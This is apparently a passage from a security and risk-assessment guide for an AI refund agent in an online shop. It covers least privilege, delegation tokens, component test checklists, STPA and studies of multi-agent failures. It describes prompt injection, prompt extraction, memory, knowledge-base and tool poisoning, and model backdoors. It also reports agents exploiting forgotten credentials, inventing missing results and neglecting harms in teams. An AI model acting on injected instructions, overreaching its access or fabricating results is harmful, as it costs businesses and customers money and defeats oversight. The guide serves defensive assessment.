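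The scheduling tool deserves the closest look. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate much like the shop's case, an organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets, but doesn't thoroughly review the component's privileges. The organisation grants broad access at start-up and the agent keeps relying on that decision, so an attacker who takes over the component can reach account functions that should have required a fresh check. The analysis of the combined system covers how such a compromise spreads. The record can show the conditions that allow it, and should state what each integration can reach and whether the software checks permission at every request or only once.

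The tool needs a name, an address and a time slot to book a collection, but not order histories or the refund function. The agencies' example of excessive access is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The team should also record the tool's version, because a supplier can change what a tool does without changing its name.

### Credentials and least privilege

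An agent identifies itself to each integration with a credential, such as a password, key or digital certificate. Giving it an employee's login is the quickest setup, but the payment log will then show that employee issuing every refund. After a bad refund, the shop can't tell whether she or the agent was responsible, and it can't cut off the agent's access without locking her out too.

NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and access rights, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. The binding matters for accountability because the shop needs to know who the agent was acting for and which manager is responsible for it. A log entry that reads only "support agent" is better than one with the wrong employee's name, but it leaves out both facts.

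Some credentials are much safer than others. A static API key is a fixed code that one program uses to call another. It doesn't prove who is calling, so anyone who finds it in a settings file or a log can use it, often to reach the whole service. A token can be limited to a narrower use. For example, the shop's identity system could issue one for a single ticket that works only at the payment system and expires after ten minutes. A thief could still use it during that time unless the system also makes the caller prove that it holds a matching secret key. NIST points out that standards for this already exist, including OAuth 2.0 for granting limited access and SPIFFE for identifying running software, so a shop doesn't have to wait for new ones designed for agents.

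Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. The support agent's access to every account breaks this rule. It would be better to give the agent access only to the account of the customer who wrote in, and to remove that access when the ticket closes.

Least privilege is harder to apply when nobody knows in advance what access the agent will need. Booth and colleagues ask, as an open question, how to establish it for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". This is hard for a general research assistant but easier for the support agent, because refund tickets resemble each other. The shop can go through a few hundred old tickets, list the access each one required and refuse the rest, with an employee to handle the exceptions. The team should then also consider what data the agent could combine. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge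 the sensitivity of data that an agent has brought together, and whether the user may see the result. An order history and a delivery address may be harmless separately, but a thief who had both could work out where to find an expensive camera.

Formal permissions may also understate what an agent can reach. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit a weakness or find a forgotten credential while looking for a way to finish its task. Suppose an old administrator password sits in a file on the agent's server. Nobody granted the agent that password, so the authority table won't list it, but the agent can still use it. Before signing off the record, someone should search the agent's environment for forgotten credentials.

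The inventory under GOVERN 1.6 can help enforce all of this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations keep a trusted registry of agents and regularly compare it with the agents that are running. They also advise refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. This kind of inventory is more useful than a spreadsheet because an agent can't log in until its team has registered it. For the support agent, the entry would hold its owner, its credentials and a link to the full record.

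NIST's work on identity is still at an early stage. The concept paper requested comments, until 2 April, on a possible demonstration project. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that it received over 600 formal responses. The August post drew on those comments, and on 27 October Booth and three colleagues published a second post, on design principles for agent identity systems. The project is to produce a practice guide with example set-ups built from commercial products. Its first phase covers agents inside an enterprise and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it won't help the shop with agents that its customers send.

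### Passing permission from user to agent to sub-agent

An agent usually acts for somebody else, so the record should show where each permission came from. Looking up an order for a customer could work like this:

1. The customer signs in, and the shop's identity system establishes who she is.
2. The system gives the agent a short-lived token that names both her and the agent, and allows it to read her orders only.
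3. The agent presents the token to the order database, which checks it and returns her orders.
4. If the agent hands part of the work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent gets a narrower token, perhaps for one order.
5. Each system logs the whole chain, from the customer to the sub-agent.

A ticket that arrives by email identifies the customer only by an address, which a sender can forge. Until the customer signs in, the agent can't use her permissions and should give only general answers.

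The chain protects against the confused deputy problem, in which a user with few rights gets a program with many rights to do something the user could not. A customer attempts this when she enters someone else's order number. If the token covers only her own account, the database refuses the request even if the model submits it.

Refunds need a different arrangement because the customer can delegate her right to see her own orders, but she has no right to issue herself a refund. That authority comes from the shop. The agent therefore reads orders under the customer's grant and issues refunds under the shop's, and the payment system should check that each refund is for an order in the account of the customer who asked. A record that says only "acts on behalf of the customer" would omit the shop's grant. Serving many customers at once adds a complication, and South's *Identity Management for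 Agentic AI* treats agents that act for several users as a separate use case. The shop can avoid most of this complication by giving each ticket its own token and never reusing it for another.

Permissions should narrow as they pass from one agent to the next. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification in development for passing along the details of a grant, as a way to help ensure this. But giving each sub-agent a smaller permission doesn't guarantee a smaller total. During a recall, the shop might let ten sub-agents issue refunds of up to $500 per refund, a tenth of the support agent's limit. Together, they could still pay out money as fast as their tools allow. The shop needs a single budget for the recall, which the payment system reduces with every refund, whichever sub-agent requested it.

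The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would also bar agents from changing their own privileges. They would let an agent delegate privileges only if the grant is approved or has both an expiry time and a recorded chain of delegation. The shop should require all three, because an approved sub-agent whose grant has no expiry date could still issue refunds months after the recall.

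## Assessing each component

Once the team has recorded the agent's scope, authority and integrations, it can assess each component separately. Testing whether the payment system rejects an unapproved $6,000 refund is much easier than working out, after a bad refund, which of eight components let it through.

### The subcategories on components

Four parts of the framework apply to components, and all four cover parts bought from outside suppliers. In AGORA's copy of the Core:

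- MAP 4.1 calls for a documented way of finding the technical and legal risks of each component, including the risk of infringing somebody's intellectual property.
- MAP 4.2 calls for a record of the internal controls on each component.
- GOVERN 6 covers the organisation's policies on third parties (6.1) and its contingency plans for failures in third-party data or AI systems "deemed to be high-risk" (6.2).
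- MANAGE 3 covers regular monitoring of third-party resources (3.1) and of the pre-trained models an organisation builds on (3.2).

For the support agent, MAP 4 could mean one page per component, listing its risks and controls. GOVERN 6.2 means having a plan for when the supplier's model stops working. The shop would then have to answer more than 300 tickets a day by hand, so having employees take over would work only if there are enough of them.

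NIST's Playbook entry for MAP 4.2, which myctrl.tools reproduces, suggests using documentation templates and lists of approved software, and treating a supplier that hampers risk mapping as a sign of increased risk. The rule about suppliers is useful because a supplier could otherwise look safer by answering fewer questions. EPIC, a US privacy group, interprets the Playbook's advice on Manage as a call for companies to take responsibility for third-party systems. If the model the shop bought leaks a customer's address, the customer will complain to the shop, no matter who trained the model.

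### Singapore's register of agent risks

MAP 4 doesn't list the risks to look for. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has a draft list that can save a team some of this work. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, set out the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, with a register of 46 risks and suggested controls for each. They trace the risks to three sources:

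- components, meaning the model, instructions, tools and memory
- design, meaning how agents connect, what access they have and how people monitor them
- capabilities, meaning what the system can do on its own, such as run code, search the web or pay money

The focus on capabilities is new. Khoo and colleagues argue that a list of tools is a poor guide to risk, because many tools duplicate each other and a single tool can do many things. For example, the shop's payment system might issue refunds, create discount codes and change a saved card, but appear in the inventory only as "refund tool".

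The support agent's ability to pay refunds is what they call "Business Transactions". The shop could follow it through the framework like this:

1. The team declares that the agent exchanges money with people outside the shop.
2. The register links this capability to two risks, unauthorised transactions and leaked payment credentials.
3. The team rates unauthorised transactions from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. It might choose 4 for both, since the agent can pay $5,000 without approval and some customers already try to cheat.
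4. The team compares the ratings with minimum levels that the shop has set. If the minimum is 3 on both scales, the risk needs controls.
5. The team picks controls from the register. They include asking the user to confirm each transaction, confirming through a separate channel when something looks suspicious, and letting the agent only propose transactions, which separate software then carries out.

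User confirmation would achieve little here because the user is the customer, who would confirm her own refund. The shop would have to ask an employee instead. Separate software is the most valuable of these controls. Besides matching the order to the customer, it could check that the refund doesn't exceed the price and that nobody has already refunded the order. If someone manipulated the model, these checks would block a $5,000 refund for a $40 kettle, but not a $40 refund for a kettle that arrived intact.

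The method can drop risks that still need controls. In a worked example about a research agent, Khoo and colleagues start with 38 risks and keep 10, for which they prescribe 17 controls. They drop the risk of a compromised model, giving it the lowest likelihood because the system already uses models from trusted suppliers. Using trusted suppliers is itself a control, but the risk it addresses is no longer listed as needing one, so a later team could switch to an untested model without noticing that it had removed a safeguard. The example also excludes any risk with a likelihood below 4, however severe. The shop should first rate the inherent risk, before counting any controls, and keep every severe risk on the list.

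The framework is also new, and Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated it empirically. Their second example counts 48 applicable risks, although the register contains only 46. The framework works well as a source of ideas but not as a complete list.

### A checklist for the support agent

The checklist below covers the agent's eight components. The team should agree on the last column before testing starts, for the same reason it sets its risk tolerance in advance.

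| Component | What can fail | Evidence to collect | Test | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It misreads tickets or the refund policy, or contains a hidden trigger | Exact version, system card, supplier's test results | Replay old tickets whose correct outcome the shop knows | More wrong refunds than the shop's own staff make |
| System instructions | They are vague, contradict the policy or contain secrets | Full text, owner, history of changes | Send tickets the policy doesn't cover, and ask the agent to reveal its instructions | A password or key in the text, or a refund where an employee should have decided |
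| Memory | False or private notes carry over to later tickets | What the agent may store, from whom and for how long | Plant a false promise in one ticket, then open an unrelated one | The promise changes a refund, or one customer sees another's data |
| Retrieved data | It is out of date, or somebody has altered it | Who can edit each source, date of the last change | Add hidden instructions to test copies of documents | The instructions lead to a refund or a leak |
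| Tools | They accept requests they should refuse | Version, permissions, supplier's security tests | Call each tool directly, without the model | Any forbidden request succeeds |
| Scaffolding | It repeats an action, skips a check or never stops | List of software packages, settings for each limit | Cut off a tool halfway through a task | The shop pays twice, or a limit fails to stop the agent |
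| Credentials | They reach too much, leak or never expire | Scope, expiry date and storage place of each | Try each one on data it shouldn't open, then cancel it | It opens another customer's account, or still works after cancellation |
| Human approval | Staff approve without checking | Requests per day, what the approval screen shows | Mix known bad refunds into the queue | Staff miss more than the shop's limit, or the agent can pay without them |

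The support agent fails the credentials row before anyone runs a test, because its record shows that it can open every account in the shop. The shop has to narrow that access first.

Passing a test is stronger evidence for some components than for others. A payment system that refuses one $6,000 request will almost certainly refuse the next, because ordinary code applies the same rule each time, but a model may answer the same ticket differently on two days. If the model handles *n* randomly chosen tickets without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 tickets without an error, that upper limit is about 1%, which could mean 100 mistakes a month for this shop.

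The team can take its terms for deliberate attacks from NIST's catalogue. The November draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Its wording may change after the comment period, so the attack names here follow the last final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). That edition also gives attacks codes, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. Recording the code and edition with each test makes the checklist easier to update when the new edition is final. The catalogue can't replace the rest of the checklist because it leaves out failures without an attacker, such as a misread refund policy.

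### The model

The attacks that matter most for a bought model happen before the shop receives it. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. In model poisoning, the attacker offers a model that is already corrupt. Either can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a certain word or phrase. The model could handle 9,999 tickets correctly and then pay any amount requested in the one ticket that contains the trigger.

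Old tickets won't reveal a backdoor unless one happens to contain the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both further training by the buyer and extra safety training. They add that buyers can often audit open-source code but may be unable to inspect a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the same way. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, with coding agents, poisoned datasets and saved copies of models can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine.

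The shop therefore has to rely on knowing where the model came from and limiting what it can do. If it downloads the model, it can compare the file's cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, with the one the supplier publishes. It should also test the exact file it will run. Suppliers often shrink models by storing their numbers less precisely, and Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker can prepare a model that seems harmless at full size but becomes harmful when shrunk.

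Even a good result is provisional. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger it. In June, NIST (2026) announced a proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports monitoring and updating AI systems continuously. The record of each passing result should therefore include the date and model version.

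### Instructions, memory and retrieved data

Vassilev and colleagues call a prompt injection direct when the agent's own user writes the hostile text, and indirect when a third party plants it in something the agent will read. A customer who writes "ignore the refund limit" is attempting a direct attack. If a third party planted a similar instruction in the scheduling tool's reply, the attack would be indirect, and banning dishonest customers wouldn't stop it.

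Under the checklist, an injection blocks release only if it leads to a refund or a leak. No current defence stops every injection, so a shop that blocked release whenever the model followed one would probably never release an agent. If the model follows an injection but the payment system rejects the request, the control has worked, though the team should still record the attempt.

Users can also get the model to reveal its system instructions, which is called prompt extraction. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60% of prompts for some models and datasets. The shop should assume that customers will read its instructions, and keep passwords and fraud thresholds out of them. Vague wording can do as much harm. "Be generous to loyal customers" leaves the model to decide who is loyal and how generous to be. Khoo and colleagues recommend stating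 the agent's role, what it should not do and how it should act when a case is unclear.

If an agent has memory, one successful attack can keep affecting its later tasks. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security group Forcepoint X-Labs, in which an agent saves hidden text from a web page as a fact and relies on it weeks later in unrelated tasks. The memory test therefore uses two unrelated tickets. Khoo and colleagues suggest restricting the kinds of information an agent may store and logging the source of every note. The shop could let the agent remember that a customer prefers email but prevent it from storing anything she was promised about refunds.

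Retrieved data is open to knowledge base poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or hostile documents where an agent looks things up. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a single document was enough. The refund policy is easy to protect because the shop can give the agent a read-only copy and let only one named employee edit the original. Tickets and attachments are much harder to protect because anyone with an email address can submit them.

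### Tools, scaffolding and credentials

Tools are mostly ordinary software, so the team can test them without the model. It should send the refund tool a negative amount, an amount above the price, an order from someone else's account and the same request twice. The repeated request matters because scaffolding often retries when a reply is slow, and a tool that paid each time would issue double refunds.

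In tool poisoning, an attacker alters a tool or the description that the model reads when choosing it. Khoo and colleagues recommend treating tool descriptions and replies as untrusted, and testing new tool servers in a sandbox before connecting them to live systems. The team should also confirm that the version of the scheduling tool in use is the one it reviewed.

The scaffolding brings in its own software packages. Mario Vuksan argues in an October opinion piece, *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (Vuksan, 2026), that nearly all of the year's agent incidents came through the software supply chain. Even if that overstates the pattern, a team that tests its model for weeks and never checks the packages around it has its priorities wrong. Scaffolding must also handle bad output from the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe injected text that gives a model a long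 task to finish before it answers, which can make the service unusable for others. Limiting the number of steps per ticket would contain this, and the team can test the limit by giving the agent a task that never ends.

The catalogue focuses on attacks that exploit how machine learning works, so it doesn't cover ordinary password theft. It does include "compromising connected resources", in which injected instructions make an agent leak data from systems it can reach. The team's search for forgotten credentials should include the model's input, because a customer may be able to extract any key the model can read. The team should also time how long a cancelled credential keeps working, because an agent that can still pay refunds for an hour after an employee cancels its access doesn't have a usable emergency stop.

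### Human approval

The shop can measure how well staff approval catches bad refunds by adding known bad ones to the queue, with the payments disabled. If it adds 20 in a month and the staff approve 8, approval stops about 60% of bad refunds. That figure is rough with only 20 cases, but the team should use it instead of assuming that a person will catch every bad refund.

The approval screen needs its own check. Researchers have used indirect prompt injection to make models write false summaries, so an employee who sees only the agent's summary may approve a refund based on the attacker's false information. The screen should show the order, the price and the original ticket, taken directly from the shop's systems.

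### What a buyer can learn about a model

The shop didn't train its model, so it has to get much of its evidence from others. The usual starting point is the system card, in which a supplier describes a model's abilities, known weaknesses and safety test results. The team should check that the card covers the exact version it will use, and look for tests of how the model uses tools and handles hidden instructions. Khoo and colleagues rank reading the card as a best practice for high-risk systems, but they make a structured comparison of several models a basic requirement. They are right to give the comparison priority, because a supplier chooses what goes into its own card and hasn't tested the model against the shop's refund policy.

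A supplier's test results should include the test conditions. Suppose the supplier reports that hidden instructions succeed in 1% of attempts. If a fraudster sends 100 tickets and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The shop should ask how many attempts the testers made for each attack, which safeguards were on and which tools the model had. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations can miss weaknesses that an attacker with more time, money or luck would find.

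Outside evaluators have less reason than the supplier to make the model look good. Their reports are still worth checking for who paid, which version they tested, how much access they had and whether the supplier could remove findings. They may also have studied different dangers. For example, a finding that a model refuses to help make weapons is reassuring, but it is very little evidence of how the model handles a dishonest claim for a broken kettle.

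A component inventory, or bill of materials, lists the software packages in a product and their versions. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats, can also describe AI models and datasets. When someone discloses a flaw in a package, an organization with an inventory can find out in minutes whether its agent is affected. The inventory doesn't show whether the listed parts are safe, and a poisoned model can appear in it under its correct name and version. The entry for training data may also be nearly empty, because few developers of large models publish key details of their data sources.

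Some questions will remain open. The shop could record them for MEASURE 1.1 in a short table.

| Question | What the shop found | What it does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Could outsiders have altered the training data? | The supplier doesn't publish its sources | Treats the model as untrusted and enforces limits in the payment system |
| How often does the model obey text hidden in attachments? | The supplier tested it with different tools | Sends tickets with attachments to employees until its own tests are complete |
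| Can the supplier change the model without notice? | The contract doesn't cover this | Asks for a fixed version and repeats the ticket test every week |
| Does the scheduling company keep customers' addresses? | No reply to two requests | Raises the supplier's risk and looks for an alternative |

Each entry also needs an owner and a review date. If the team has no answer, it should write "unknown" instead of leaving the cell blank.

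### Why a component can pass alone and fail in the agent

A test result holds only for the permissions and inputs that the testers used. Suppose the courier company tested its scheduling tool with its own dispatchers, who typed in addresses and could see only that day's collections. In the support agent, a model fills in the same fields with text from customers' tickets, and the tool may have permissions the dispatchers didn't have. The company's report could therefore be accurate but not apply to the shop's use of the tool.

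The same is true of the model. Vassilev and colleagues note that building a model into an application can open new routes for attack, and that tools make the consequences more serious. A model that follows one hidden instruction in 1,000 may be good enough for a chatbot, where the usual result is an odd reply. In the support agent, that one instruction could cost $5,000. Other failures arise only when sound components pass work to each other, so component tests can't reveal them. At this stage, the team can write the permissions and inputs beside each passing test result, compare them with the agent's record, and repeat the test wherever they differ.

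## Analysing how the components interact

The support agent could pay out money it shouldn't even if all eight of its components passed their tests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write in their May 2026 guidance that "component-level analysis is insufficient" for agents.

Engineers knew long before AI agents existed that components can work individually and still fail together. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander. When the lander unfolded its legs, very sensitive sensors detected the movement and sent a brief signal. The computer treated the signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines while the lander was still 40 metres up. Every component performed as designed, as Thomas notes in *STPA Introduction* (2024), so testing the legs, sensors and computer separately could easily have found nothing wrong.

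According to Leveson and Thomas, adding up separate assessments works only if each component operates independently and behaves the same alone as it does in the whole. There must also be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and analysts must be able to examine the interactions two at a time. The support agent violates all of these assumptions. The model's requests depend on what the tools return, and the scheduling tool receives different inputs from those its maker tested. Notes that the agent saves on one ticket affect how it handles the next. A wrong refund might also occur only when three things coincide, such as an ambiguous ticket, a false note and a slow payment system.

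### The guidance's five risk categories

The six agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories:

- privilege risks, where an agent has more access than its task needs, like the support agent's access to every account
- design and configuration risks, such as software that checks a permission only at start-up
- behaviour risks, where an agent reaches its goal in a way nobody wanted, for example by refunding every customer who complains in order to keep satisfaction scores high
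- structural risks, which come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world
- accountability risks, where nobody can work out which component or decision caused a bad refund

The agencies' example of a structural risk starts with a small flaw in how several agents coordinate. The agents keep replanning and handing each other vague tasks until the system runs short of resources. Some tasks fail, an agent invents the missing results, and the next agent accepts them as true. One agent then picks a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system. The agencies don't estimate how often such failures occur, so their scenarios can prompt a team's own analysis, but the team will need another source for likelihoods.

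### The reliability of long tasks

Suppose a refund takes ten steps, from reading the ticket to writing the reply, and each step succeeds 99% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

or about 90%. Over 10,000 tickets a month, something would go wrong on roughly 960. A fifty-step task would succeed only 61% of the time. For the ten-step task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would need a success rate of about 99.9%. The calculation assumes that the agent never notices and repairs its own mistakes, which some agents do.

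The calculation also assumes that the steps fail independently. A shared cause of failure can make the true success rate higher or lower than the calculated one. If the only failure is that the supplier's model is unavailable for 1% of tickets, all ten steps fail on those same tickets and the other 99% succeed.

For safeguards, a shared cause has the opposite effect, because it makes them more likely to fail together. If an automatic check and an employee each miss one bad refund in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. But if both rely on the same false summary from the model, they may miss the same refunds, and both could miss as many as one in 100. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar case in aviation. A manufacturer had calculated that its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.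 The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, but the battery fault also shut down the unit that powered that system.

The 99% figures may be wrong for the combined system, because a tester who checks the refund step alone gives it the correct order number. In the real task, an error in the first step can give every later step the wrong order.

Agents that run on the same model also share causes of their behaviour. In an experiment reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to divide their requests between two services. A group completed the maximum of eight jobs if it sent at least six requests to one service and at least two to the other. In some groups every agent received the same number as an input, while in others each agent received a different number. With two of the models, the groups' results differed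 markedly between the two cases, but the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate, so testing them one at a time would have shown almost no difference.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a related effect in a routing experiment, where a shared warning led agents running on the same model into a harmful collective response. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, and none of the agents did. If the shop's ten recall sub-agents all run on one model, they may all misread the recall notice in the same way, and having one check another's refunds would then catch few of the mistakes.

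### How a compromised tool reaches the refunds

A compromised tool can also lead to the confused deputy problem, in which somebody uses a trusted agent's permissions to do what they couldn't do themselves.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's example, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. Other agents come to trust whatever the purchasing agent produces. An attacker who compromises a low-risk tool in the purchasing agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

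In the guidance's customer-support scenario, the attacker takes over the scheduling tool and exploits the agent's permission, which was cached at start-up. The organisation also hasn't properly separated this agent from the others. The attacker can therefore move on to the billing and refund agents, and use them to read customers' data and manipulate payments.

Testing each component separately might not reveal any of these problems. The scheduling tool could book every collection correctly until the attack, the permission check could give the right answer at start-up, and the refund agent could handle requests from a trustworthy neighbouring agent without error.

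The shop is more exposed than the organisation in the scenario because its support agent issues refunds itself, so an attacker could reach the refunds without moving to another agent. Moving refunds to a separate agent would help only if that agent checked each request instead of trusting the support agent. The agencies recommend strict controls on such handoffs, as well as several overlapping layers of security. The shop should make sure that a single failure can't defeat several layers at once, as would happen if the same stolen credential opened both the account database and the payment system.

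### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The six agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), along with a security version, STPA-Sec, for finding such interactions in advance. They suggest a related method, CAST, for investigating incidents afterwards. Safety engineers already use STPA in fields such as aviation. It treats safety as a problem of control, so the team looks for commands that could cause harm and for reasons someone or something might issue them. The support agent's action "issue refund" can illustrate all the steps.

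The team begins with losses, which are outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable. It then lists hazards, meaning states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For refunds, a short list could be:

- Loss 1: the shop loses money.
- Loss 2: a customer goes without money that the shop owes her.
- Hazard 1: the shop has paid more on an order than it owes (leads to loss 1).
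- Hazard 2: the shop owes a refund and hasn't paid it by the deadline (leads to loss 2).

"The model misreads the refund policy" is a possible cause of either hazard, so it doesn't belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming components this early makes it easy to overlook less obvious causes. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the shop must never pay more on an order than it owes".

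Next, the team models the control structure, which shows who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back. Engineers usually draw it as a diagram with the highest authority at the top, but a table works for a small system.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Sets refund limits | Monthly refund totals |
| Employee | Approves large refunds; issues refunds on tickets she takes over | The ticket, the order and the price |
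| Support agent | Issues refunds; books collections | Order details, payment confirmations, booking numbers |
| Payment system | Moves the money | The bank's confirmation |

This table shows two faults. The agent receives a booking number when it arranges a collection, but it isn't told whether the goods arrived. The employee and the agent can also both refund the same order, and neither gets timely reports of the other's refunds.

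In the third step, the team looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular situation. A command can be unsafe in four ways.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example for "issue refund" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The agent issues no refund when the goods are faulty and the customer has asked in time | 2 |
| Giving the command | The agent issues a refund on an order that an employee has already refunded | 1 |
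| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent issues a refund before a required return reaches the warehouse, or after the deadline | 1 or 2 |
| Stopping it too soon or continuing it too long | In a recall, the agent ends the run of refunds before every affected customer has been paid, or continues after the manager has closed the recall | 2 or 1 |

The last kind applies only to commands that have a duration. A single refund has none, so the team would write "not applicable" beside it. The last kind would apply to a recall, because the agent may spend hours issuing refunds.

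Each entry should describe the real situation. "The agent issues a refund when its information is wrong" would be a poor entry because wrong information is a cause, which belongs in the next step. The team should list an unsafe action even if a safeguard already covers it, because the safeguard may fail.

Finally, the team writes causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. The second refund on an already refunded order could happen in several ways:

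- An employee refunds the order by phone, but the order database updates only overnight. The customer then emails, and the agent pays again.
- The agent's instructions don't tell it to look for earlier refunds.
- Hidden text in the scheduling tool's reply tells the agent to pay.
- The agent correctly requests one refund, but the payment system responds slowly. The scaffolding repeats the request, and the system pays both times.

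No component breaks down in the first scenario. The last scenario starts with a correct command, which is why the method also covers how other parts of the system carry out commands. To include attacks, Leveson and Thomas also ask how an adversary could forge, alter, block or read each command and each piece of feedback. For example, a compromised scheduling tool might report a collection that never took place, and the agent would refund goods the customer still has.

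The scenarios help the team choose controls. If the payment system checked its own up-to-date record before every refund, including those made by employees, it would block the second payment in all four cases. To prevent refunds before the goods come back, it would also need confirmation from the warehouse.

### Turning the analysis into enforceable rules

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting STPA to agents and having separate software enforce the resulting rules at every tool call, because an agent might not follow rules that are only in its instructions. In the paper's example, a calendar agent can list events, change them and send email. A user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues, so the three tools together leak private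 information even though each works properly.

Doshi and colleagues suggest rules that block an action, require it, allow it or ask a person to confirm it. The shop could block any refund above the price paid, require an update to the order record after each refund, allow small refunds for lost parcels and ask an employee to confirm all other refunds.

They tested the idea in a formal model of the calendar agent. Without the rules, the checking software quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none within the limits of its search. The result is promising, but they had not yet built software to enforce the rules in a working agent. The rules also depend on tools labelling their data correctly, and an attacker who controlled the scheduling tool could falsify its labels.

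The evidence for STPA comes mostly from other fields, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that people have only recently started applying it to frontier AI. Leveson and Thomas, who have an interest in the method, report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, in less time and for less money. Thomas puts the training needed to learn it properly at about 40 hours. A small team can still get useful results by checking the agent's commands against the four kinds of unsafe action, starting with the most dangerous commands.

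STPA covers the worst case and doesn't estimate how likely it is. The team can therefore take the impacts for MAP 5.1 from the STPA scenarios, but it needs test results or past incidents to estimate the likelihoods.

### Several agents working together

If the support agent starts ten sub-agents for a recall, each may do its own batch correctly while none checks the total. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of failure by comparing a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. The study covered five Claude models, typically with about 30 runs of each arrangement per model.

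In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The data made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

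In the second task, a news recommender, the agents had to balance readership against misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A good result for a single agent, or for a team on a different task, is therefore poor evidence that a new team will be safe.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and none takes responsibility for the whole. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice the harm and try to fix it. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On the recommender they accounted for 16%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers assigned the team arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours, so the evidence for this explanation is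 weaker than the evidence for the gap.

Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to combine a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder with authority to change anyone's work. Across the five models, the combination raised the sepsis score by 32 points over the ordinary team, compared with 26 for the lead alone and 15 for the specification alone. On the recommender, the combination added only about 9 points. For the recall, the shop could give one agent or employee responsibility for the total and the power to stop every sub-agent. It should still enforce the recall budget in the payment system, because a safety lead that is a model can make mistakes.

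The agents in that study shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different people but draw on the same limited resource. It covers 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models. In each setting, it compares a single agent serving everyone (the coordinator) with a team in which each user has a separate agent. The table shows results for teams whose agents could communicate.

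| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget: share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes: share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

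With the shared budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

The fourth setting involved group food orders and travel bookings in which one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In 94–99% of the teams' completed orders and bookings, the request was sent to the agent that made the final commitment. But that agent had the message in its context only 47–67% of the time, because it often committed before the message arrived, which in STPA's terms is a command given too early.

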